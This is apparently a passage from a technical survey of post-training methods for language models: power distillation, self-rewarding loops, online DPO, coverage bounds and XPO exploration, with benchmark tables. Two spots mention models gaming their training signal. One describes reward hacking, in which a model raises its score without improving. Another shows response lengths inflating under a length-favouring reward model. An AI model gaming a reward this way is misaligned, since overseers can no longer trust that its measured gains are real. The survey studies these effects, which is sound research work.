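Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues combine sampling and training in on-policy power distillation. The model being trained, called the student, writes 16 candidate responses to each question in blocks of 64 tokens. A frozen teacher, which can be a copy of the student before training, scores each block. These scores determine which candidates to drop or duplicate, as in Power-SMC, and how much weight each response gets in the student's training. The method doesn't need reference answers, and a run used only 600 prompts and 9,600 responses.

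They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K questions with itself as the teacher and a target exponent of 4. The control is ordinary on-policy distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at temperature 1/4 on text that the student has written. The figures are percentages correct with one response:

| Model | MATH500, temperature 1 | MATH500, temperature 1/4 | GSM8K, temperature 1 | GSM8K, temperature 1/4 |
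|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.3 | 70.1 | 59.3 | 76.1 |
| Ordinary distillation | 62.3 | 68.3 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Power distillation | 73.3 | 78.5 | 86.5 | 91.1 |

The comparison at temperature 1/4 is more informative because lowering the temperature takes no training. Power distillation still gained 8.4 points on MATH500 and 15.0 on GSM8K, while ordinary distillation gained nothing. On the 250 problems used to test the sampler, a single response from the trained model scored 78.4%, achieving 94% of the improvement that the untrained model got from 16 candidates. Two more training runs scored slightly higher on MATH500, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky run. However, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so results on other models matter more.

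Those gains are smaller in some cases. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 65.5% to 78.3% on MATH500 at temperature 1, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about 3 points. A DeepSeek mathematics model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning rose from 47.1% to 51.5%, although lowering its temperature had no effect.

This method may have avoided the length collapse partly because it deliberately removes the advantage of stopping early. After a candidate finishes, its weight keeps falling at the average rate of the candidates still in progress. This adjustment departs from the exact power distribution, but it is probably an improvement.

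A second loss term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the student close to the teacher's next-token probabilities at temperature 1/4, to guard against putting all the probability on one response. The best $\lambda$ depended on how much a model gained from a lower temperature before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 19.9 points that way and did best without the term. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 0.6 points and scored 4.75 points lower on MATH500 without it.

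To measure how much sharpening the student had absorbed, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared its next-token log-probabilities with those of its starting point and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means no sharpening, and a slope of 4 means that the student matches its starting point at temperature 1/4. They did this for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the 7B model as teacher and a target exponent of 4:

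| Training | Absorbed exponent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 1.14 |
| Power distillation, λ = 2 | 1.19 |
| Power distillation, λ = 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Power distillation, λ = 0 | 2.02 |

Even without the extra term, the student's exponent rose only about a third of the way from 1 to 4. The sharpening was also mostly confined to text the student had written itself, where the exponent was 2.02, compared with 1.21 on text from the starting model. This measure is limited because it compares probabilities one token at a time, while the power distribution differs from token-level sharpening by accounting for possible continuations. When trained models generated candidates for the sampler on new problems, the candidates' weights became more even, which is better evidence that the student moved toward the power distribution. The implied divergence from that distribution fell by about 22% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B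 and by 13% to 27% for Qwen3-8B-Base, depending on the number of candidates.

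## Learning from preferences over the model's current responses

In every method so far, the model itself scores the responses. Preference training usually uses judgements from another source, such as people, a separately trained reward model or a program that checks answers, but the training step is nearly the same. Checking what samples the responses and what labels them helps show whether a particular training loop is sharpening.

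### Who samples and who labels

| | The model's own labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model samples once | RLHF-Sharpening | Offline DPO |
| Current model samples every round | Self-rewarding loop | Online DPO |

When a model labels its own responses, training adds no information, so any gain has to be computational. An outside labeller can add information, but each comparison between two responses adds at most one bit.

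In the three-response example, suppose that 12 is the correct answer and $\beta=1$. With the model's own log-probability as the reward, training lowers the probability of answering 12 from 60% to 53%. With an outside reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, training instead raises it to 80%. Both results come from the formula for the KL-penalized optimum.

The labels add information only about responses the model samples. If a model rarely gives correct responses, most of its labels only rank one wrong response above another. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) accordingly describes online preference optimization as mainly reshaping what a model already produces. If the base model almost never samples a good response, the training loop may never get a label for it. XPO's exploration term addresses this problem.

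### When the model labels its own responses

The best-known self-labelling loop comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model samples four responses to each prompt.
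3. The current model grades each response out of 5, three times, and the loop averages the grades.
4. DPO trains the model on the highest- and lowest-graded responses to each prompt, skipping ties.

They ran two rounds, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on a set of 805 prompts called AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Win rate (%) | Agreement with human rankings of pairs (%) | Relative response length |
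|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 9.94 | 78.7 | 1.0 |
| After round 1 | 15.38 | 80.4 | 1.4 |
| After round 2 | 20.44 | 81.7 | 2.3 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the responses, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared the models' responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each response, and their judgements agreed with GPT-4's.

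This is close to sharpening with the model as judge, except that it also uses outside signals and the judge changes every round. Human rankings helped select the 1,630 grading examples, and training on these raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop began. The loop added only 3 more points. Another company's model, Claude 2, helped choose when to stop training. Sharpening, by contrast, keeps the base model's score as a fixed target.

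The gains were small where the model was already weak. On a ten-point benchmark, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, and the score for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues think the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, as we would expect if it works by sharpening. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead.

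Yuan and colleagues found that training on preference pairs helped, but fine-tuning on only the best responses did not. SFT-Sharpening relies on the latter, so its success probably depends on the score and the task. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving also limits the quality of the feedback and encourages reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore has the model grade its own judgements and trains it on them too.

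Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyze a simpler loop that replaces the judge's grades with the current model's log-probabilities. The current model is also the reference for the KL penalty. If training is exact, each round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta},$$

so the exponents multiply. With $\beta=1$, three rounds produce the base model's power distribution with exponent 8, and A's probability in the three-response example rises from 0.4 to 0.83. Exact rounds never change which response is most likely, so the loop approaches the same target as a single large step.

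Training over several rounds on the model's current responses may have a statistical advantage. Fu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single round trained on $n$ samples fails on at least order $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$ of prompts, up to logarithmic factors, where $\kappa_0$ is the base model's coverage coefficient. They also prove that the effect of a poor $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. However, this guarantee assumes that the top response's probability stays above a fixed minimum on every prompt and in every round, which rules out many of the worst starting points. In the single-round bound, success means only that the model gives its own top response a probability above 1/2, whether or not that response is correct. Repeated self-labelling can also make a model degenerate.

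### Online DPO

Online DPO keeps the fresh samples but takes its labels from outside. Guo and colleagues introduced one of the simplest versions in 2024, with another language model as the labeller. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Ask the labeller which response is better.
3. Train a new model on these pairs with the DPO loss, keeping the base model as the reference.
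4. Make the new model the current one.

A common variant, usually called iterative DPO, samples more responses per prompt and trains on the best and the worst.

The effect of repeated rounds depends on which model is the reference in step 3. If it is always the base model, a reward advantage of $\beta$ multiplies a response's odds by $e$, however many rounds are run. If each round uses the previous round's model, the odds are multiplied by $e$ every round, so after five rounds the factor is $e^5$, about 148. With enough rounds, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward.

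Online DPO also needs a labeller throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that this can make training considerably more expensive, and describes a cheaper compromise in which one batch of the model's own responses is generated before training and mixed with existing pairs.

### Why each batch makes the next one more informative

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why online DPO can work much better than offline DPO even without deliberate exploration. According to their coverage improvement principle, training on a large enough batch changes the model so that its next samples provide more information about the target.

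Suppose that a prompt has two kinds of response, and that the target model would give each kind half the time. The base model gives the good kind only 1% of the time. A pair is useful only if it contains one response of each kind:

| Model's probability of the good kind | Pairs containing both kinds | Pairs needed, relative to sampling from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 25 |
| 0.20 | 32% | 1.6 |
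| 0.50 | 50% | 1 |

The factor of 25 applies to every pair in offline training, but only to the first batch in online training. If that batch raises the probability to 0.2, the next batch is 16 times as informative as the first.

The theorem is about linear softmax models, which describe each response to a prompt by a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called features, and adjust only the weight $\theta$ on each feature:

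$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

The base model has $\theta=0$. The target model, which solves the KL-penalized problem for the labeller's true rewards, has unknown weights $\theta^\star$ within distance $R$ of zero. Learning the preferences means finding $\theta^\star$.

A comparison provides information only about features on which the two responses differ. Kim and colleagues therefore measure a model's coverage of the target by how much its responses vary. If $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of the features of responses sampled from $\pi$, coverage is the smallest $C$ for which

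$$\mathbb{V}(\pi_{\theta^\star})\preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi).$$

In other words, no combination of features varies more than $C$ times as much under the target as under $\pi$. The last column of the table gives $C$ for the two-kinds example. The local coverage $C_\star(r)$ is the largest $C$ for any model within distance $r$ of the target. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and can be as large as $e^{2r}$, but may be far smaller.

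Let $r_k$ be a bound on the distance from the target after $k$ rounds, and $n$ the number of pairs per round. With high probability,

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{A}{n}\,C_\star(r_k),$$

where $A$ collects the factors that don't depend on coverage, apart from a logarithm of $n$. A smaller distance improves the coverage of the next batch, which reduces the distance again.

For example, if the formula held exactly with $R=3$, $C_\star(r)=e^{2r}$ and $A/n=0.01$, the distance would fall from 3 to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. Five batches from the base model would only reduce it to about 0.9, and matching the online result would take over 300 batches. Progress stops near 0.1 because coverage is then almost perfect and the remaining error is ordinary sampling noise.

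### The two bounds and their assumptions

Write $C$ for $C_\star(R)$, the coverage at the start. To get within distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, the total numbers of labelled pairs are

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{online}}=\tilde O\!\left(\max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big\}\right).$$

The offline bound is a worst-case lower bound for any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the base model. The online figure is an upper bound for online DPO.

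The factor multiplying $C$ has changed from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, it falls from 10,000 to about 4.6. The overall saving is usually smaller, because online DPO still has the $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term. With $R=10$ and $C=e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$, the online total is about 1 million and the offline total about 220 million. These totals leave out constants and the factors that depend on the number of features, so only their rough ratio is meaningful.

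Both methods need about $C$ pairs before they learn much. Online DPO's guarantee requires each batch to have at least that many, so splitting a fixed labelling budget into many tiny batches could lose the benefit.

Kim and colleagues also show that equal batches use more data than necessary if coverage gets worse fast enough with distance. Batches must be large early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, but they can be smaller in between. With this schedule, the number of rounds no longer depends on $\varepsilon$.

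The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labeller reports them without bias. A biased labeller would lead the model to the labeller's own preferences.
- Some setting of the weights reproduces the target exactly.
- The target's responses vary at least a little in every feature direction.
- Local coverage doesn't grow too erratically with distance. This is mild, because the bound $e^{2r}$ can always stand in for it.
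- $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which amounts to bounded rewards. Otherwise the online bound gains a factor of $e^{4\beta R}$.

The linear model is probably the biggest simplification. Its features stay fixed, whereas fine-tuning a language model changes its internal representations, and $C$ is hard to compute for a real model. The theorem gives good reason to think that fresh samples help, but it doesn't give a way to calculate how many preference pairs to collect.

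### Better samplers and exact rewards

Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the data from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, which they compute before training from the features alone. They choose this distribution by optimal experimental design, a statistical method that picks observations so that no quantity of interest is poorly measured. Two rounds are then enough, each with about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, and neither number depends on the initial coverage.

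This works because the fixed distribution can include responses that the base model rarely produces. Constructing that distribution is the main obstacle in practice, because it requires a separate calculation for every prompt over all possible responses, and a language model has far too many possible responses. Kim and colleagues did not test this sampler on a language model.

Reward distillation trains the model on the difference between two responses' rewards instead of on preference labels. When the labeller is a reward model, converting its scores into preferences loses information. Under Bradley–Terry, a response whose reward is higher by 1 is still labelled worse 27% of the time. One version of reward distillation uses the same squared loss as RLHF-Sharpening, with an outside reward in place of the base model's log-probability.

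Without the noise, the error can fall in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Halving it then takes about twice as many pairs instead of four times as many, until the reward model's own errors prevent further improvement. REBEL, an earlier distillation method, has the compounding problem described above because it uses the previous round's model as its reference. Kim and colleagues suggest either keeping the base model as the reference or subtracting the reward that the model has already absorbed.

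### Experiments with fresh and stale pairs

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) that on-policy sampling and lowering the probability of rejected responses both make training mode-seeking, meaning that it concentrates probability on some good responses instead of spreading it over all of them. This resembles sharpening, except that preference learning uses an outside signal to choose the responses.

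Tang and colleagues (*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, 2024) also found a clear advantage for online training. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain this advantage by itself. The models trained offline were better at picking the preferred response from a pair but worse at generating good responses, which resembles the gap between scoring and generating that self-improvement is meant to close.

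Kim and colleagues ran two comparisons of their own. On a summarization task with a small model, Pythia-1.4B, online DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO leveled off and then got worse after one pass through its data. For general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with labels from a reward model. The figures are AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, adjusted for response length. The untrained model scored 31.97%:

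| Method | Offline, final | Online, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.26 | 39.83 | 43.16 | 45.44 | – | – |
| Distillation with soft preference labels | 36.45 | 37.89 | 41.38 | 43.99 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.85 | 40.84 | 43.02 | 43.81 | 43.63 | 42.90 |
| REBEL with absorbed reward subtracted | – | 39.02 | 42.16 | 42.67 | 43.90 | 44.07 |

Every method with an offline version did better when trained online, though offline DPO still achieved about 70% of online DPO's gain. REBEL's performance declined after the third round, as Kim and colleagues predicted, but their corrected version's did not. The faster theoretical rate for distillation was not evident in these results, since ordinary online DPO scored highest.

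These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of fresh samples. In the summarization experiment, online DPO got a new set of labelled pairs every round, while offline DPO trained five times on the first set, so the online model had five times as many labels. A better control would draw five labelled sets from the base model. The results are consistent with the coverage improvement principle, but the experiments didn't measure coverage and so don't test it directly.

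Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, provide a cleaner test. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the model that generates the responses copied the latest weights. For mathematics, a program compared answers with an answer key. For chat, a reward model scored the responses. GRPO, which is fully online, served as a comparison. NuminaMath is a large collection of competition problems, and Arena-Hard is another chat benchmark:

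| Generator refreshed | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
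| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO got a little over half of the improvement on MATH500 and a little under half on AlpacaEval. In mathematics, refreshing the generator every 100 updates did as well as refreshing it after every update, given standard errors of about 1.2 points. So the samples need to be fairly recent but don't have to come from the exact current model. This makes training more efficient, because one can generate responses in large parallel batches. Chat training needed more frequent refreshes, since an interval of 100 updates was unstable with only 1,000 training prompts.

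In the mathematics runs, the entropy of the next-token probabilities fell sharply with every method except offline DPO. The offline DPO samples came from the old model, so the measurement would have missed a fall. Outside labels evidently don't stop a model from concentrating its probability, so a drop in entropy can't show whether a loop relies on the model's own labels or on outside ones.

Fresh samples don't always win. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared a model's own responses with static ones from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback, and used the same preference model to label both. They trained each model for two rounds. The figures are length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates:

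| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 always did better with its own responses than with static pairs, and two rounds of training on its own responses brought its score to 44.5%. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained more from static pairs at first and more from its own responses afterwards. Static pairs looked better for Phi-2 throughout, though most of those differences are small enough to be noise. Sun and colleagues suggest that models first need diverse responses and later high-quality ones.

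Coverage offers a similar explanation. The offline lower bound depends on the coverage of the model that produced the pairs, so pairs from another source can work better than a weak model's own samples if they cover the target better. Once the model has improved, its own samples may cover the target better. For a model that has only had supervised fine-tuning, it seems sensible to start with existing pairs and then switch to online DPO.

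But another model's responses can also be a poor substitute for the model's own. In *CroCo* (2026), which studies training across languages, DPO on responses from aya-3B improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to where the responses came from, not their quality, although the smaller model's responses may well have been worse too.

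Some of the advantage of online training may come from the labeller. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) gave offline and iterative DPO the same initial preference data. Iterative DPO used this data to train a separate preference model, which then labelled new responses. By the data-processing inequality, those labels contain no information about the true preferences beyond what was in the original data, but iterative DPO outperformed offline DPO with both Pythia models they tried.

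They found that the separate preference model judged new responses more accurately than the reward implicit in the DPO-trained model, even though both started from the same checkpoint. They then trained on the original pairs with the preference model's probabilities as soft labels, without sampling any new responses. This performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. Lanchantin et al. and Sun et al. used the same labeller for fresh and stale pairs, so a better labeller can't explain their results. Still, someone with a fixed set of human preferences should try soft labels before building an online loop.

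The labeller's flaws also matter more when the model keeps generating new responses for it to judge. Lanchantin and colleagues found that their reward model favored long responses and that the chat model's responses grew longer during online training. Training on chat alone lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and math together raised it to 57.3%. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a weaker language model as the labeller and warns that it may work less well online unless it is continually updated as the trained model changes.

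## Optimistic exploration with XPO

Online DPO learns only from responses the current model happens to sample, which is called passive exploration. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can therefore miss a rare good response for a very large number of rounds. They propose XPO, which adds one term to the DPO loss to push the model away from its usual responses.

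### How online DPO can get stuck

In Proposition 2.1, Xie and colleagues consider a single prompt with two possible responses. For any KL coefficient $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a base model from which online DPO, using one labelled pair per round, can stay at least 1/8 below the best KL-penalized reward for $\frac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds.

In their construction, a good response G has a reward of 1 and an ordinary response O has a reward of 1/2. The base model produces G with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$:

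| KL coefficient β | Base model's probability of G | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.082 | About 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.0019 | About 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000037 | About 134,000 |

If both responses in a pair are O, the label carries no information, and the DPO loss is $\log 2$ for every model. Nothing in the loss therefore moves the model away from the base model until G appears. The chance that G never appears in that many rounds is more than one in three.

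The base model changes along with $\beta$ from row to row of the table, so the table doesn't show that lowering $\beta$ makes online DPO worse at finding a particular response. A response with probability $p$ takes about $1/(2p)$ pairs to turn up, whatever $\beta$ is. A small $\beta$ matters because it makes very rare responses worth learning. At $\beta=0.01$, a reward advantage of 0.125 over the alternative would be enough for the target model to give G half the time, even though the base model gives it less than four times in a million.

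The proof allows only two candidate models, the base model and the optimum, and breaks ties in favor of the base model. The tie-breaking is realistic, since a pair of identical responses produces no gradient. But a real language model rarely writes the same response twice, and labels on two mediocre responses can still move the model toward better responses that share some of their features. The proposition therefore shows that passive exploration can fail badly, not that it usually does. Xie and colleagues note that the same argument applies to iterative and offline DPO.

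### The algorithm

XPO starts with the base model and no preference data. Each round $t$ has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x_t$.
2. Sample one response $y_t$ from the current model $\pi_t$ and another, $\tilde y_t$, from the base model.
3. Ask an outside labeller which response is better, and add the labelled pair to the data.
4. Train the next model on all the pairs so far, using the loss below.

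$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\left\{\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;i)\right\}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of models that training could produce, $\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;i)$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$, and $\eta$ is the optimism weight. After the last round, XPO keeps whichever model has the highest KL-penalized reward on validation data.

The new term is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the base model's responses, so minimizing it makes those responses less likely. The term needs no extra sampling, because the responses are already in the data, and adding it to an existing DPO program takes about one line of code. With $\eta=0$, the method is online DPO except that one response in each pair comes from the base model.

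Xie and colleagues report that drawing both responses from the current model can make the algorithm explore too little when $\beta$ is small, even if the base model covers the good responses well. A more general version of XPO can draw the second response from any fixed model, or from a mixture of all the models trained so far.

### Why the extra term is optimistic

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a standard principle in reinforcement learning. The learner acts on the explanation that predicts the highest reward among those that fit the data. It then either gets a high reward or collects data that corrects the prediction.

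XPO never estimates rewards explicitly, so the connection is not obvious. It comes from DPO's formula for reading rewards off a model. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ in that formula is the value of the prompt, meaning the highest KL-penalized reward that any model can get on it. Write $r_\pi$ and $V_\pi$ for the rewards and the value that a model $\pi$ implies. For a base-model response $\tilde y$,

$$V_\pi(x)-r_\pi(x,\tilde y)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\tilde y\mid x)}.$$

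The left side measures how much the best achievable result improves on $\tilde y$ under the model's implied rewards. Since $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is fixed, lowering $\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$ increases this gap. If two models fit the labels equally well, XPO therefore selects the one that implies more room for improvement over the base model.

The two-response problem with $\beta=0.01$ shows this effect. If both responses in the first pair are O, the DPO loss is 0.693 under both candidate models. But the log-probability of O is almost zero under the base model and −37.5 under the optimum, so XPO selects the optimum for any positive $\eta$. The next round then almost certainly samples G. XPO finds the optimum after one pair, while online DPO may need more than 134,000 pairs.

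The same example shows why $\eta$ can't be too large. Suppose that G is actually worse than O by 1/2. Each comparison of G with O then raises the DPO loss of the model that favors G by 0.092 on average, relative to the base model, while the bonus lowers that model's total loss by $37.5\eta$. The labels can therefore correct the model's preference for G only if $\eta$ is below about 0.0025. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the bonus grows at the same rate as the difference in DPO loss.

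The bonus also doesn't determine which responses gain probability. With two responses, only the other one can gain it, but a language model has many alternatives, and most of the strings it rarely writes are gibberish. XPO relies on the DPO loss and the limits of $\Pi$ to keep the model away from them.

### The guarantee and coverability

Theorem 3.1 of Xie and colleagues rests on these assumptions:

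- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$.
- $\Pi$ contains $\pi^\star$, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective.
- No model in $\Pi$ differs from the base model by more than a factor of $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$ on any response.
- Each training step finds the exact minimum of the loss.

Let $J_\beta(\pi)$ be the KL-penalized reward of a model. For a suitable $\eta$, the model $\hat\pi$ that XPO returns after $T$ rounds satisfies, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

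$$J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{coverability}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\rho)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

The required $\eta$ is proportional to $\beta$ and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. Halving the error takes about four times as many labelled pairs.

Coverability describes how well the best possible single sampling distribution $\mu$ would cover every model in $\Pi$. For one prompt it is

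$$\min_{\mu}\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\sum_y\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(y\mid x),$$

and for a set of prompts it is the average of this quantity. In the two-response problem, one model nearly always gives O and the other nearly always gives G, so coverability is just under 2. Sampling each response half the time would cover both models. By contrast, the optimum is about 268,000 times as likely as the base model to give G when $\beta=0.01$. Guarantees for passive exploration depend on ratios like this one, while XPO's depends on coverability and has no explicit factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

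However, coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses. This happens when $\Pi$ contains, for every possible response, a model that almost always gives that response. A large network with freely adjustable weights may come close to this. Coverability is small only when the models in $\Pi$ are similar or share some structure.

Xie and colleagues also prove a more general theorem that replaces coverability with a measure of how often a new model's responses can expose errors that earlier data missed. For problems described by $d$ known features, this measure grows roughly linearly with $d$. So the guarantee is more informative if fine-tuning changes the model in a limited number of ways, which seems plausible but is hard to verify.

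The proof splits a model's shortfall into two parts:

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi^\star(\tilde y\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta_\pi(y,\tilde y)-\Delta_r(y,\tilde y)\big]$$

$\Delta_\pi$ is the reward difference that the model implies between two responses, and $\Delta_r$ is the true difference. The bonus controls the first part by lowering $\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$. The second part is the error in predicting reward differences between the model's own responses and the base model's, so XPO collects labels on such pairs. But those labels are for responses from earlier models, and the current model may generate new ones. Coverability limits how many times that can happen.

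Exact training is also a strong assumption. For models that are linear in fixed features, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent can reliably find its minimum. But XPO's objective also includes the log-probability $\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$, which is concave in the same parameters, and minimizing a concave function can leave training in a poor local solution. The whole objective is convex when $\beta$ is large compared with $R_{\max}$, but Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, where exploration matters most.

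### Large reward differences

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ multiplies the error, so the number of pairs needed grows with the square of that factor, $e^{4R_{\max}}$. The squared factor is about 55 for $R_{\max}=1$ and about 485 million for $R_{\max}=5$.

The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which preferences become nearly certain when the reward gap is large. A response whose reward is 5 points higher than its rival's wins 99.3% of the time, and one whose reward is 6 points higher than the same rival's wins 99.8%. Telling these two responses apart from their comparisons with the rival takes a very large number of labels. If they were compared directly, the better one would win 73% of the time.

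Xie and colleagues considered the exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, and all earlier guarantees had it too. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing where the second response in each pair comes from can avoid this factor. If that response always comes from the base model, an improving model soon wins nearly every comparison, so it learns little about how to improve further.

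Their algorithm, SE-POPO, divides training into about $R_{\max}$ stages. Throughout a stage, the second response comes from the model that the previous stage produced. Each stage raises the reward by at least a constant amount while the sampler is still poor, so the comparisons stay informative. SE-POPO also changes the bonus to reward a high predicted win rate against the sampler, instead of a high implied value. The number of pairs it needs is

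$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward, $d$ is the number of features and $\mathcal R$ is the set of possible reward functions. For $R_{\max}=5$, the factor $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000. The main result assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is linear in the features, although an appendix extends it. Because the two theorems have different assumptions and hidden constants, only the growth rates are comparable.

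Chen and colleagues tested the choice of sampler using iterative DPO without a bonus. After two rounds, drawing both responses from the current model gave almost the same win rate against the base model as drawing one from the base model (86.95% and 86.83%), but a higher average reward (−3.35 and −4.09). After three rounds, the win rates were 91.24% and 89.44%. The result supports their explanation, since a model trained against a weak opponent can keep beating it without getting much better.

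### Results with a language model

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a version of Llama-3-8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning. They trained it for three rounds, each with about 20,000 prompts and two responses per prompt, and a preference model supplied the labels. The control was iterative DPO with the same settings and no bonus:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-adjusted, %) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
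|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |

XPO finished about 2 points ahead of DPO on both chat benchmarks and 3 points ahead on GSM8K. But Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on the chat benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so a single run of each method can't establish gains of this size. The GSM8K gap arose mainly because DPO lost almost 5 points after the first round, while XPO lost less than 1.

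On the other academic benchmarks, XPO's final model scored slightly higher than DPO's on four and lower on four. The largest difference was on TruthfulQA, where XPO scored 59.74 and DPO 61.79.

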